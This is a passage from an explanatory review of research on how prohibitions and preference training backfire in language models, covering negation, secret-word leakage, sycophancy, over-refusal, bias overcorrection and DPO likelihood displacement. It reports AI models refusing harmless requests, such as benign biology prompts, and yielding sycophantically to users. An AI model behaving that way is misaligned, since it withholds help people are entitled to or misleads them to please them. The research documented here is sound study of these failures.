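Rana found that the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern cannot predict failure. Attention shows where a head gets information, not how the model uses it. To avoid "Paris", a model needs the information that "Paris" is the forbidden word. The first version of the paper had classified failures without checking how often the same signs appeared in successes.

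Some individual attention heads do seem to matter. Mann and colleagues switched off each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct in turn. About 27% of the heads had been raising the forbidden word's probability, 30% had been lowering it, and the rest had little effect. Just 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, and the strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13.

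These amplifying heads may just be copying words from the prompt. Niu and colleagues traced priming to 3–10% of heads, and Liu and Chu traced its sentence-level form to 2–4%. In both studies, switching these heads off greatly reduced the effect. No prompt in either study contained a ban, so neither tested whether the same heads amplify forbidden words. Testing this would show how much of the apparent rebound is ordinary priming.

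This explanation involves the middle layers and Rana's involves the last layers, but they don't necessarily conflict. The two studies used different models, and attention heads in the middle layers can bring in information about a word that later layers use to raise that word's score.

### The Pink Elephant problem

Developers often want a chatbot to avoid a whole topic, not just one word. Castricato, Lile and colleagues named this the Pink Elephant problem in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024). The system prompt tells the chatbot to avoid one subject, the pink elephant, and to discuss an alternative, the grey elephant. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might have to avoid discussing American ones. The test conversations led naturally toward the forbidden subject, and some users asked about it directly.

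Their remedy, Direct Principle Feedback, is a form of preference training. A language model first writes a conversation in which the chatbot brings up the forbidden subject in its last reply. The model then criticizes that reply and rewrites it without the subject. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot to prefer the rewritten reply to the original. In Constitutional AI, an earlier method, a model revises answers according to written principles and then ranks new ones. Direct Principle Feedback skips the ranking because each revision supplies a better and a worse answer.

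The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject, with and without the instruction to avoid it.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after the training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after the training | 34% | 15% |

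Only OpenHermes-7B got worse when told to avoid the subject, by just 3 points, with a stated uncertainty of 1.3 points. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, because GPT-4 judged the replies and counted any direct or indirect mention. A chatbot that said it could not discuss American universities might therefore count as having mentioned them. The untrained OpenHermes models sometimes answered the question and then apologized that they were not allowed to discuss it.

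The training roughly halved how often the models mentioned the subjects under the instruction. It also worked on pairs of subjects absent from training, which suggests that the models learned to avoid whatever the system prompt named. Without the instruction, they mentioned the subjects as often as before, so the training had not made them avoid these subjects in general.

### Newer and larger models

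Larger models can keep a word out of a text and still reveal it through the story they tell. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word, but one written for "violin" described a stringed instrument of warm amber wood, and one written for "lighthouse" followed an old man up a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

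Holtzman and West measured this leakage by showing a second copy of the model two stories written with different secret words and asking it which story matched a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also tested prompts that gave the word without asking the model to keep it secret, and prompts with a stronger instruction to avoid all related themes and images.

| Writer | Word given, no secrecy | "Do not mention or hint" | "Actively avoid" all related themes |
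|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

Whether the milder ban backfired depends on the baseline. Compared with giving the word without restriction, the ban reduced leakage in every model except Opus 4.6. Compared with never giving the word, which should leave the guesser at 50%, it moved the stories toward the word in four of the five models. A developer who adds "don't hint at violins" to a prompt that never mentioned music may therefore get more musical imagery, though the output probably won't mention violins.

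The stronger instruction pushed the guesser's accuracy well below 50% for most models, meaning their stories resembled the secret less than an unrelated story did. One model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious man smashing plates and speeding down a highway. This succeeds at keeping a theme out of the text, but it overcorrects if the aim is secrecy, because a reader can look for what is conspicuously missing. Reversing the guesser's choices recovered most of the original signal, but models asked to name the secret outright did so for only 2 of 210 stories, compared with 45 of 210 under the milder ban.

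Leakage grew with size in the two model families that Holtzman and West compared. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Larger models probably use the system prompt more throughout a long text, including the word they are supposed to leave out. Short jokes showed no leakage, mainly because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the secret was.

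Giving a model something else to focus on helped in most cases, much as thinking of a red Volkswagen helped people who were trying not to think of a white bear. With a substitute word, Llama 4's leakage of the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, about the level of chance, while the substitute leaked at 71%.

Negative wording can also make models less likely to follow an instruction that contains no forbidden word to prime them. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for answers of an exact length. On average, 11 models complied 50% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 29% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

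However, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the positive version. In a separate test on nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end reduced compliance from 55% to 37%. Sentence structure therefore matters as well as negation. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) also found that two of the coding agents it tested complied less often with prohibitions than with direct instructions. Both studies compare one wording with another, so they show that some prohibitions are weaker than positive instructions, but not that prohibitions backfire.

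## Do models overcorrect when made less flattering, safer or fairer?

Models often overcorrect. Training a model to resist pressure from users can also make it ignore good evidence, and training it to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse harmless ones. These are overcorrections rather than reversals, because the targeted behavior still moves in the intended direction. Reversals are less common. Researchers have found a few in studies of sycophancy and more in studies of social bias, where the goal is a neutral midpoint that a model can overshoot.

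### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or giving in to them without good reason. A common test is to challenge a model's correct answer and record whether the model changes it. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, but it would also keep its wrong answers when users pointed out real mistakes.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-turn test that measures both yielding and updating. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure, without giving a reason. The yielding rate is the share of right answers the model abandons. If the first answer is wrong, the second turn supplies a reference note that supports the right one, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers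 the model corrects. For example, a model that credits Tchaikovsky with a concerto by Max Bruch should change its answer after reading an encyclopedia sentence about Bruch's concerto. In another version, the user presents the same note as a personal opinion.

The test covered four open models and four sets of questions: common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), facts about obscure subjects (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and math problems (AQuA). Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B yielded on 71% of its right answers on average and updated on 61% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B yielded on only 17% and updated on 54%.

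Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to keep its correct answers under pressure. The table gives the changes in percentage points for two of the models.

| Model and questions | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | Near success |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | Success |
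| Llama-3.1-8B, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | Overcorrection |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | Overcorrection |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | +12.6 | +12.6 | +11.3 | Reversal |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | +17.4 | +2.3 | +5.7 | Reversal |
| Qwen3-8B, EX-FEVER | +4.5 | −6.3 | −4.9 | Reversal |
| Qwen3-8B, AQuA | +9.9 | −1.7 | +2.3 | Reversal |

On EX-FEVER, the training reduced more of Llama-3.1-8B's useful updating than of its yielding. A true-or-false question has only two possible answers, so a model can learn to resist pressure just by never changing its answer. The results on PopQA show that this loss is not inevitable. Across the two Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, the training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. At least one measure of updating fell in nine of them, though by three points or less in three of the nine.

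Qwen3-8B yielded more on all four datasets after training that was supposed to make it yield less. The evidence is strongest on PopQA, where it abandoned roughly 40 more answers out of about 250. On TruthfulQA, the increase was only about six out of 48. The model rarely yielded before this training, which left little room for improvement but does not explain why it got worse. When Ma and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the same data, yielding fell on three of the four datasets, though by only 0.3 points on PopQA. The reversal therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the examples.

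### Do yielding and updating share the same machinery?

If a model uses the same internal components to yield and to update, suppressing one behavior will tend to suppress the other. Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron's response to the second turn changed the model's preference between the right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding were also among the 50 that most influenced updating. Two random sets of 50 neurons would almost never overlap.

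They also computed a direction for each behavior by averaging the change in activations that the second turn caused. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity between the yielding and updating directions averaged between 0.40 and 0.84 across models and datasets.

The cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because both directions compare a conversation that has a second turn with one that does not, and so include whatever effect any second message has. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a cosine of 0.785 between two related directions, but withdrew the measurement after shuffled labels still gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. The overlap in neurons is harder to dismiss, because the method weights each neuron by its estimated effect on the answer.

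Removing parts of a model gives more direct evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for weights that supported sycophantic answers, using only examples in which a user applied pressure. Setting 1,000 of the model's billions of weights to zero cut the share of answers that changed under pressure from 57% to 38% on new questions and left general abilities nearly the same.

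The change also weakened the effect of reliable sources. When the model was wrong and a reliable source stated the right answer, the source raised that answer's log-odds by 6.1 before the change and by only 2.9 after it. A separate search that used only reliable sources picked out 39% of the same weights, compared with 1% for a search based on recalling facts. The two behaviors therefore rely partly on the same weights.

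Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two directions. If v_y is the yielding direction and v_u the updating direction, they removed from v_y the part that lies along v_u:

v_y′ = v_y − [(v_y · v_u) / (v_u · v_u)] v_u

They did the same in the other direction, then tried 36 combinations of model, location and target. A combination counted as selective if it raised both measures of updating without increasing yielding. Separating the directions increased the number of selective combinations from 5 to 10. The gain is modest, and the test used only about 120 questions. In the best result for Llama-3.2-3B, the model yielded on two fewer questions and updated on one more.

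### Can a model resist pressure and still accept corrections?

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 questions that the models had previously answered incorrectly, with the user tentatively suggesting the right answer. The models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted the suggestion only 27.4% (Mistral), 35.2% (LLaMA2) and 46.7% (Qwen2.5) of the time.

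There is no figure for the same models before fine-tuning. The nearest comparison is a prompt to think step by step, with which they accepted 61% to 75% of the suggestions. Fine-tuning probably caused an overcorrection, but its size is uncertain. The ideal acceptance rate is also unclear, because the user gave no evidence and a model cannot tell from the wording whether a guess is correct.

The method that Beigi and colleagues propose did better both at accepting correct suggestions and at resisting false claims. It rewards each step of a model's reasoning for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer. Models trained this way accepted 65% to 80% of the correct suggestions. When a question contained a false claim from the user, they answered correctly 43% to 50% of the time, compared with 20% to 24% for the fine-tuned models.

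Prompts against sycophancy can also have overly broad effects. Shapira and colleagues tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions, adding a suggested answer from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also responds much less to reliable information.

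They then added system prompts that told the models not to agree too readily with users. The prompts mentioned only users, but they also made the models less likely to follow trustworthy sources. Across the recent models, the reduction in following users had a correlation of 0.87 with the reduction in following trustworthy sources. This is an overcorrection, although half of the suggestions were wrong, so not all of the lost updating would have been useful.

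In one of their comparisons, a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy about facts slightly reduced it on factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of moral judgments that the model reversed under pressure from a user rose from 33% to 66%. That increase is a side effect if the developer cared only about facts, but the vector backfired on moral questions if the developer wanted the model to yield less in general.

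The apparent conflict between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes may come partly from how researchers test for it. Lee told four small open models that their answer seemed wrong, asked whether they were sure, and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on the same 1,000 questions.

| Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
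|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With a short reply, the challenge seemed useless or slightly harmful. With a longer one, the model abandoned somewhat more right answers but corrected far more wrong ones. If a is the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, the change in accuracy is

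(1 − a)c − ak

For the longer replies, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 0.057. A challenge helps whenever a is below c / (c + k), which is 76% in this case. More accurate models have more correct answers to lose when asked to reconsider.

Lee also steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers and read its final answer without letting it reason first. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy did not change. Someone who counted only the abandoned right answers would have concluded that the steering worked completely.

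### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If the model learns this too broadly, it also refuses safe requests that merely look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Researchers call this kind of overcorrection over-refusal. (Preference training can also lower refusal rates when developers want to raise them, which is a reversal.)

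Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model safe prompts that sound risky and counting the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench test and 214 from XSTest. A second language model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, instead counted a refusal only when two judge models agreed, which gives lower rates than using either judge alone.

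The choice of prompts matters even more. In August 2026, Jordan tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public test sets. The models refused few of the prompts in the classic over-refusal tests. Developers may have largely fixed the kinds of mistakes these tests cover without fixing over-refusal in general.

Some refusals come from separate safety classifiers that providers run to block certain prompts, so retraining the model would not remove them. Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals.

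Over-refusal can be far more common in a specialized field. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials with benign prompts about biological research, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures come from only 12 prompts, each repeated five times, so they may not represent biology questions in general. The overall rates imply that both models refused every trial with the more sensitive prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused only one of all 180 trials, including those with sensitive prompts, so its low rate does not show that it is better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones.

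### Why safety training overshoots

Suppose a training set pairs thousands of dangerous requests with refusals, and many of those requests contain words such as "kill" or "poison". It also pairs ordinary requests that contain no such words with helpful answers. A model could fit this data by refusing dangerous requests, but refusing requests with alarming words would fit it almost as well. The model ends up relying on the words, so it also refuses harmless requests that contain them.

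The cues can be ordinary words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful wording from harmful training requests, and called what remained, which was often ordinary, "refusal triggers". A model's internal activations were closer to those for the triggers on harmless requests it refused than on harmless requests it answered. This fits the explanation but does not prove that the triggers caused the refusals.

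*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the model's output on another. Throughout safety training, this influence was particularly high between toxic prompts and prompts that only seemed toxic, so teaching the model to refuse the first kind also affected its output on the second.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, show how this can happen even when the training data includes harmless look-alikes with the correct, helpful answers. For a harmless prompt x, they define the model's preference for refusing as

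m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

Training changes the weights according to gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the error on an example. Let h be the average gradient from the harmful examples. Let g_r be the gradient for teaching the model to refuse x, and g_a the gradient for teaching it to answer x. After a small training step of size η on the harmful examples, the preference for refusing x changes by approximately

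Δm ≈ η (g_r − g_a) · h

The change is positive if h is more closely aligned with g_r than with g_a, in which case learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse x. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful examples were also similar to one another, so their effects added up. The gradients from the harmless look-alikes varied more, so they corrected the error less consistently.

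Their remedy removes the part of each look-alike's gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful gradients. It also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. Together, these changes reduced over-refusal by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next best method, without making the model less safe.

Training against sycophancy has a similar gap. The examples reward a model for keeping its answer under pressure but include no cases where it should change its answer. Ma and colleagues added examples of justified updating. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to pressure 26.4 points less than before training, and its justified updating rose by 0.9 to 9.7 points instead of collapsing. However, 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset still improved on one measure and got worse on another.

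### Overshooting a neutral point

Making a model refuse more harmful requests always brings it closer to the goal, at least on those requests. But reducing a model's social bias can push it past neutral, so that it favors the other side. StereoSet, a common test of this bias, compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to one that contradicts the stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral. A method overcorrects if it moves the score past 50, and backfires if the score ends up further from 50 than it started.

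*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods, including its own, BiasUnlearn, on StereoSet and a similar test, CrowS-Pairs. BiasEdit makes small changes to a model's weights, and Self-Debias uses prompts that describe the unwanted behavior to make biased words less likely.

| Model, bias and test | Method | Before | After | Result |
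|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, professions, StereoSet | BiasEdit | 68.4 | 40.3 | Overcorrection |
| Llama-3-8B, gender, StereoSet | BiasEdit | 75.3 | 44.7 | Overcorrection |
| Mistral-7B, race, CrowS-Pairs | BiasEdit | 54.7 | 41.5 | Reversal |
| Llama-3-8B, race, CrowS-Pairs | Self-Debias | 59.1 | 61.6 | Small reversal |
| Llama-3-8B, professions, StereoSet | BiasUnlearn | 68.4 | 50.0 | Success |

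BiasEdit flipped the favored side for professions in Llama-3-8B but moved the score closer to neutral, from 18.4 points away to 9.7. For race in Mistral-7B, a slightly smaller overshoot left the model further from neutral than it began, because the original bias was only 4.7 points. Overcorrection is therefore most likely to leave a model more biased than before when the original bias was small. The 2.5-point increase under Self-Debias instead strengthened the original bias, but a difference that small could be noise.

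BiasUnlearn trains a model to forget stereotyped sentences and retain ones that contradict the stereotypes. To guard against overshooting, it swaps the two sets if the score for one type of bias falls below 50 during training, which pushes the model back.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession each time. They tested all four biases after each of the 160 runs. Their main measure combines the stereotype score S with L, the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one:

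combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

On a score that combines bias and language coherence, the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs, and the other categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. A lower score can mean more bias, less coherent language or both, so other biases may not have grown in all of those checks.

Averaged over all methods and categories, stereotype scores rose in Gemma-2B, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. For a developer who wanted these models to be less biased overall, the interventions backfired on average. When a method reduces the targeted bias but increases another, the increase is better described as a side effect, even though users may care about it just as much.

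Prompts designed to reduce bias often have a weak effect or none, rather than causing a reversal. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether models linked "he" and "she" to stereotypical occupations. The occupations with the strongest bias before the researchers turned the task into a prompt tended to have the strongest bias afterward, with correlations of at least 0.94. The amount of bias could still change. In Llama-3-70B, simply posing the task as a multiple-choice prompt cut the average bias from 22% to 10%. But none of the prompts designed to reduce bias did so consistently across models, tasks and groups.

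### The same fix can help one model and harm another

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, tested whether these simulated people change their minds as real people do. They used data from 526 American voters who had met to discuss politics in 2019. They gave models a description of each voter, including age, race and party, and asked the same questions before and after a balanced policy briefing.

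The real voters' hostility toward the opposing party fell by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale. The simulated voters' hostility fell by 1.36 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 6.5 times as much, but rose by 0.50 in GPT-5.1. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on topics such as pasta and gardening, hostility fell by 0.75 in both models. The briefing's political content, not just the extra text, therefore caused the rise in GPT-5.1.

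The researchers call a result a reversal when the model moves in the opposite direction from the real voters, and an overshoot when it moves in the same direction but too far. They tried to correct both by showing each simulated voter responses from others before asking the questions again. In GPT-5.1, the share of questions with a reversal fell from 80% to 20%, but there were only five questions, so this was a drop from four to one. In Gemini, the share fell from 40% to 20%, but the overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human change.

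The added discussion brought GPT-5.1's simulation closer to the real voters. With Gemini, it corrected the direction of change on one more question but made the size of the average change much less realistic. Gemini's simulated voters still moved in the right direction on average, but the fix backfired if the aim was to match the size of the human change.

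## Can preference training move a model the wrong way?

Preference training can make the answers it is meant to encourage less likely, and the lost probability sometimes goes to answers with the opposite meaning. This is one possible reason DPO made Qwen3-8B yield more to users when it was supposed to yield less. The problem arises because the training measures how the two answers in a pair compare, not how likely either one is.

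### What DPO rewards

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. For each pair of answers to a prompt, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability the model gives the whole answer y, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. Each log ratio is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if less likely. As before, σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. β is a positive number that sets how much the gap between the two log ratios counts.

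The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%. Training could raise the preferred answer to 20% and cut the rejected one to 2%. It could also cut the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. Either way, the preferred answer ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss is the same. But in the second case, all other answers together rise from 80% to 94.5%, and the loss does not depend on what they are.

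Several groups had noticed that preferred answers often become less likely during DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and showed that it can defeat the purpose of the training. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers even as training reduces the loss.

### A reversal with three words

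A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the matching entries of two lists of numbers and adding the results. One list is the model's hidden state, meaning its activations after the last layer, and the other is the token's output vector. In an invented model with a three-word vocabulary, the output vectors are No = (2, 0), Never = (2, −1) and Yes = (0, 2). If the hidden state is (1, 0), the scores are 2, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 6%.

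Suppose a developer trains this model to prefer "No" over "Never". The gap between the two log-probabilities equals the gap between the two scores, so moving the hidden state along No − Never, which is (0, 1), widens it fastest. The table shows the result when the output vectors stay fixed and β is 1.

| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 47% | 47% | 6% | 0.69 |
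| (1, 0.5) | 51% | 31% | 19% | 0.47 |
| (1, 1) | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.31 |
| (1, 2) | 12% | 2% | 87% | 0.13 |

"No" gains a little probability at first as "Never" loses it, but the score of "No" stays at 2 throughout. The score of "Yes" rises twice as fast as the score of "Never" falls. By the last row, the loss is much lower and the model outputs "Yes".

This happens because the vectors for "No" and "Never" are so similar. Both have a 2 as their first entry, which initially made them likelier than "Yes", and subtracting one vector from the other removes it. The small remaining difference happens to point toward "Yes". The reversal requires no motive to resist and no contrary persona, and the model receives no instruction that it could defy.

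Displacement does not always backfire. If the developer trains the same model to prefer "No" over "Yes", the hidden state moves along (2, −2). When it reaches (2, −1), "No" has fallen to 27%, but "Never" has risen to 73% and "Yes" has almost disappeared. Displacement is a boomerang effect only if the answers that gain probability are much worse than the preferred one, which Razin and colleagues call catastrophic displacement. They call it benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one.

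Both kinds occur in real models. Razin and colleagues asked three small models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
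|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

The last row has the largest drop but is harmless, because the model still wrote "yes", with different capitalization or spacing. The size of a displacement is therefore a poor predictor of whether it is harmful.

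Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between many training examples, answers with many tokens, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. In these experiments, Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-token answers, and also in models that had not been fine-tuned first, so none of these factors is necessary. More training examples can still worsen displacement.

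### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same thing can happen to a safety-trained model. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench test set. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model (a program that scores the quality of answers) picked the better one. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on its pairs.

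| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

This is a clear boomerang effect. The comparison is with the same model before training, the drops are far too large to be noise, and similar drops appeared on prompts the researchers had held out of training. Safety training often has to balance refusal against helpfulness, but this training had no helpfulness goal that could explain the drops.

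For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair teaches the model to prefer one way of refusing over another, much like preferring "No" over "Never". The two refusals produce similar hidden states, so lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers the probability of the preferred one. Some of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the request.

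To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The first term is large when the two answers have similar hidden states. The second term subtracts the preferred answer's similarity to itself, because that similarity tends to push the answer's probability up. A higher score should therefore mean more displacement.

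They tested this by training models on sets of 512 answer pairs from a general preference dataset, with low, medium or high scores. The preferred answers lost more probability as the scores increased, but became more likely when the scores were lowest. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict displacement, so pairs that look different as text can still cause it.

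Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals. The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length because a long rejected answer raises the score. Training on these pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Training on human-labeled answers from many different models also avoided the problem.

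Similar refusals don't fully explain the drop in refusal rates. Pairs in which both answers complied also had high scores, and training on those pairs alone lowered refusal rates too. Some of that drop would be expected even without displacement, because training on such pairs rewards an answer that complies.

### Changing the loss

Filtering discards most of the data in this case, so many researchers change the loss instead. The commonest remedy adds a term that rewards the preferred answer's own probability:

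L_total = L − λ log π(y⁺|x)

The setting λ controls the strength of the new term. *GroupDPO* (2026) tested four losses that compare groups of answers. Without the term, the preferred answers became substantially less likely under all four losses, and adding it largely prevented this. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) calls the term crucial for performance and gives it a weight of 0.2. The TeleChat developers also excluded the tokens that end an answer from the loss, because both answers contain them and training would otherwise raise and lower their probability at the same time.

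The right weight for the extra term can be hard to find. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the term may fail to fix the problem if its weight is too low, but dominates training and pulls the model far from the reference model if its weight is too high. In the refusal experiment, the extra term stopped refusal rates from falling, but filtering the data raised them more.

Protecting the preferred answers also does not protect everything else. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs about company filings, with the extra term weighted at 0.5. The preferred answers kept almost the same probability, and more than 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. The pairs did not cover two of the tasks Yuan tested. Accuracy fell by 30 percentage points on one, which required replying with one of five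 labels, but barely changed on the other, which required extracting details from a filing. Yuan ran no version without the extra term, so the experiment does not show whether the term limited the damage or contributed to it.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, looked for a loss that avoids displacement without an extra term. DPO's loss is derived from the goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the reference model. They proved that the same loss also follows from a weaker goal, which requires closeness only on the answers in the training data. Under mild assumptions, every optimal solution to the weaker goal cuts the probability of those answers, including the preferred ones, to at most 1/e (about 37%) of the original. With some other measures of closeness, displacement is no longer guaranteed, but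 they did not prove that it never happens.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, replaces β for each answer with

β / (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

If a preferred answer becomes half as likely as it was, SquaredPO doubles its β, which should strengthen the pull back toward the reference model. In tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, the preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO.

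The quality of the summaries changed too. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the original model's, so a score below 50% means training made them worse.

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Pipano and colleagues trained a model using standard settings for DPO, and after two passes through the data it performed worse than the original. Displacement worsened over the same period, but the experiment cannot show that it caused the decline, since training for too long can harm a model in other ways. SquaredPO avoided the decline but barely improved on the original model.

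Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, try to learn from pairs of similar answers instead of discarding them. Their method, ComPO, makes many small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines those changes into one update. In the pairs they inspected, the update moved both probabilities the right way or left them unchanged. They found that adding ComPO improved most scores on general chat tests, but they did not repeat the refusal experiment.

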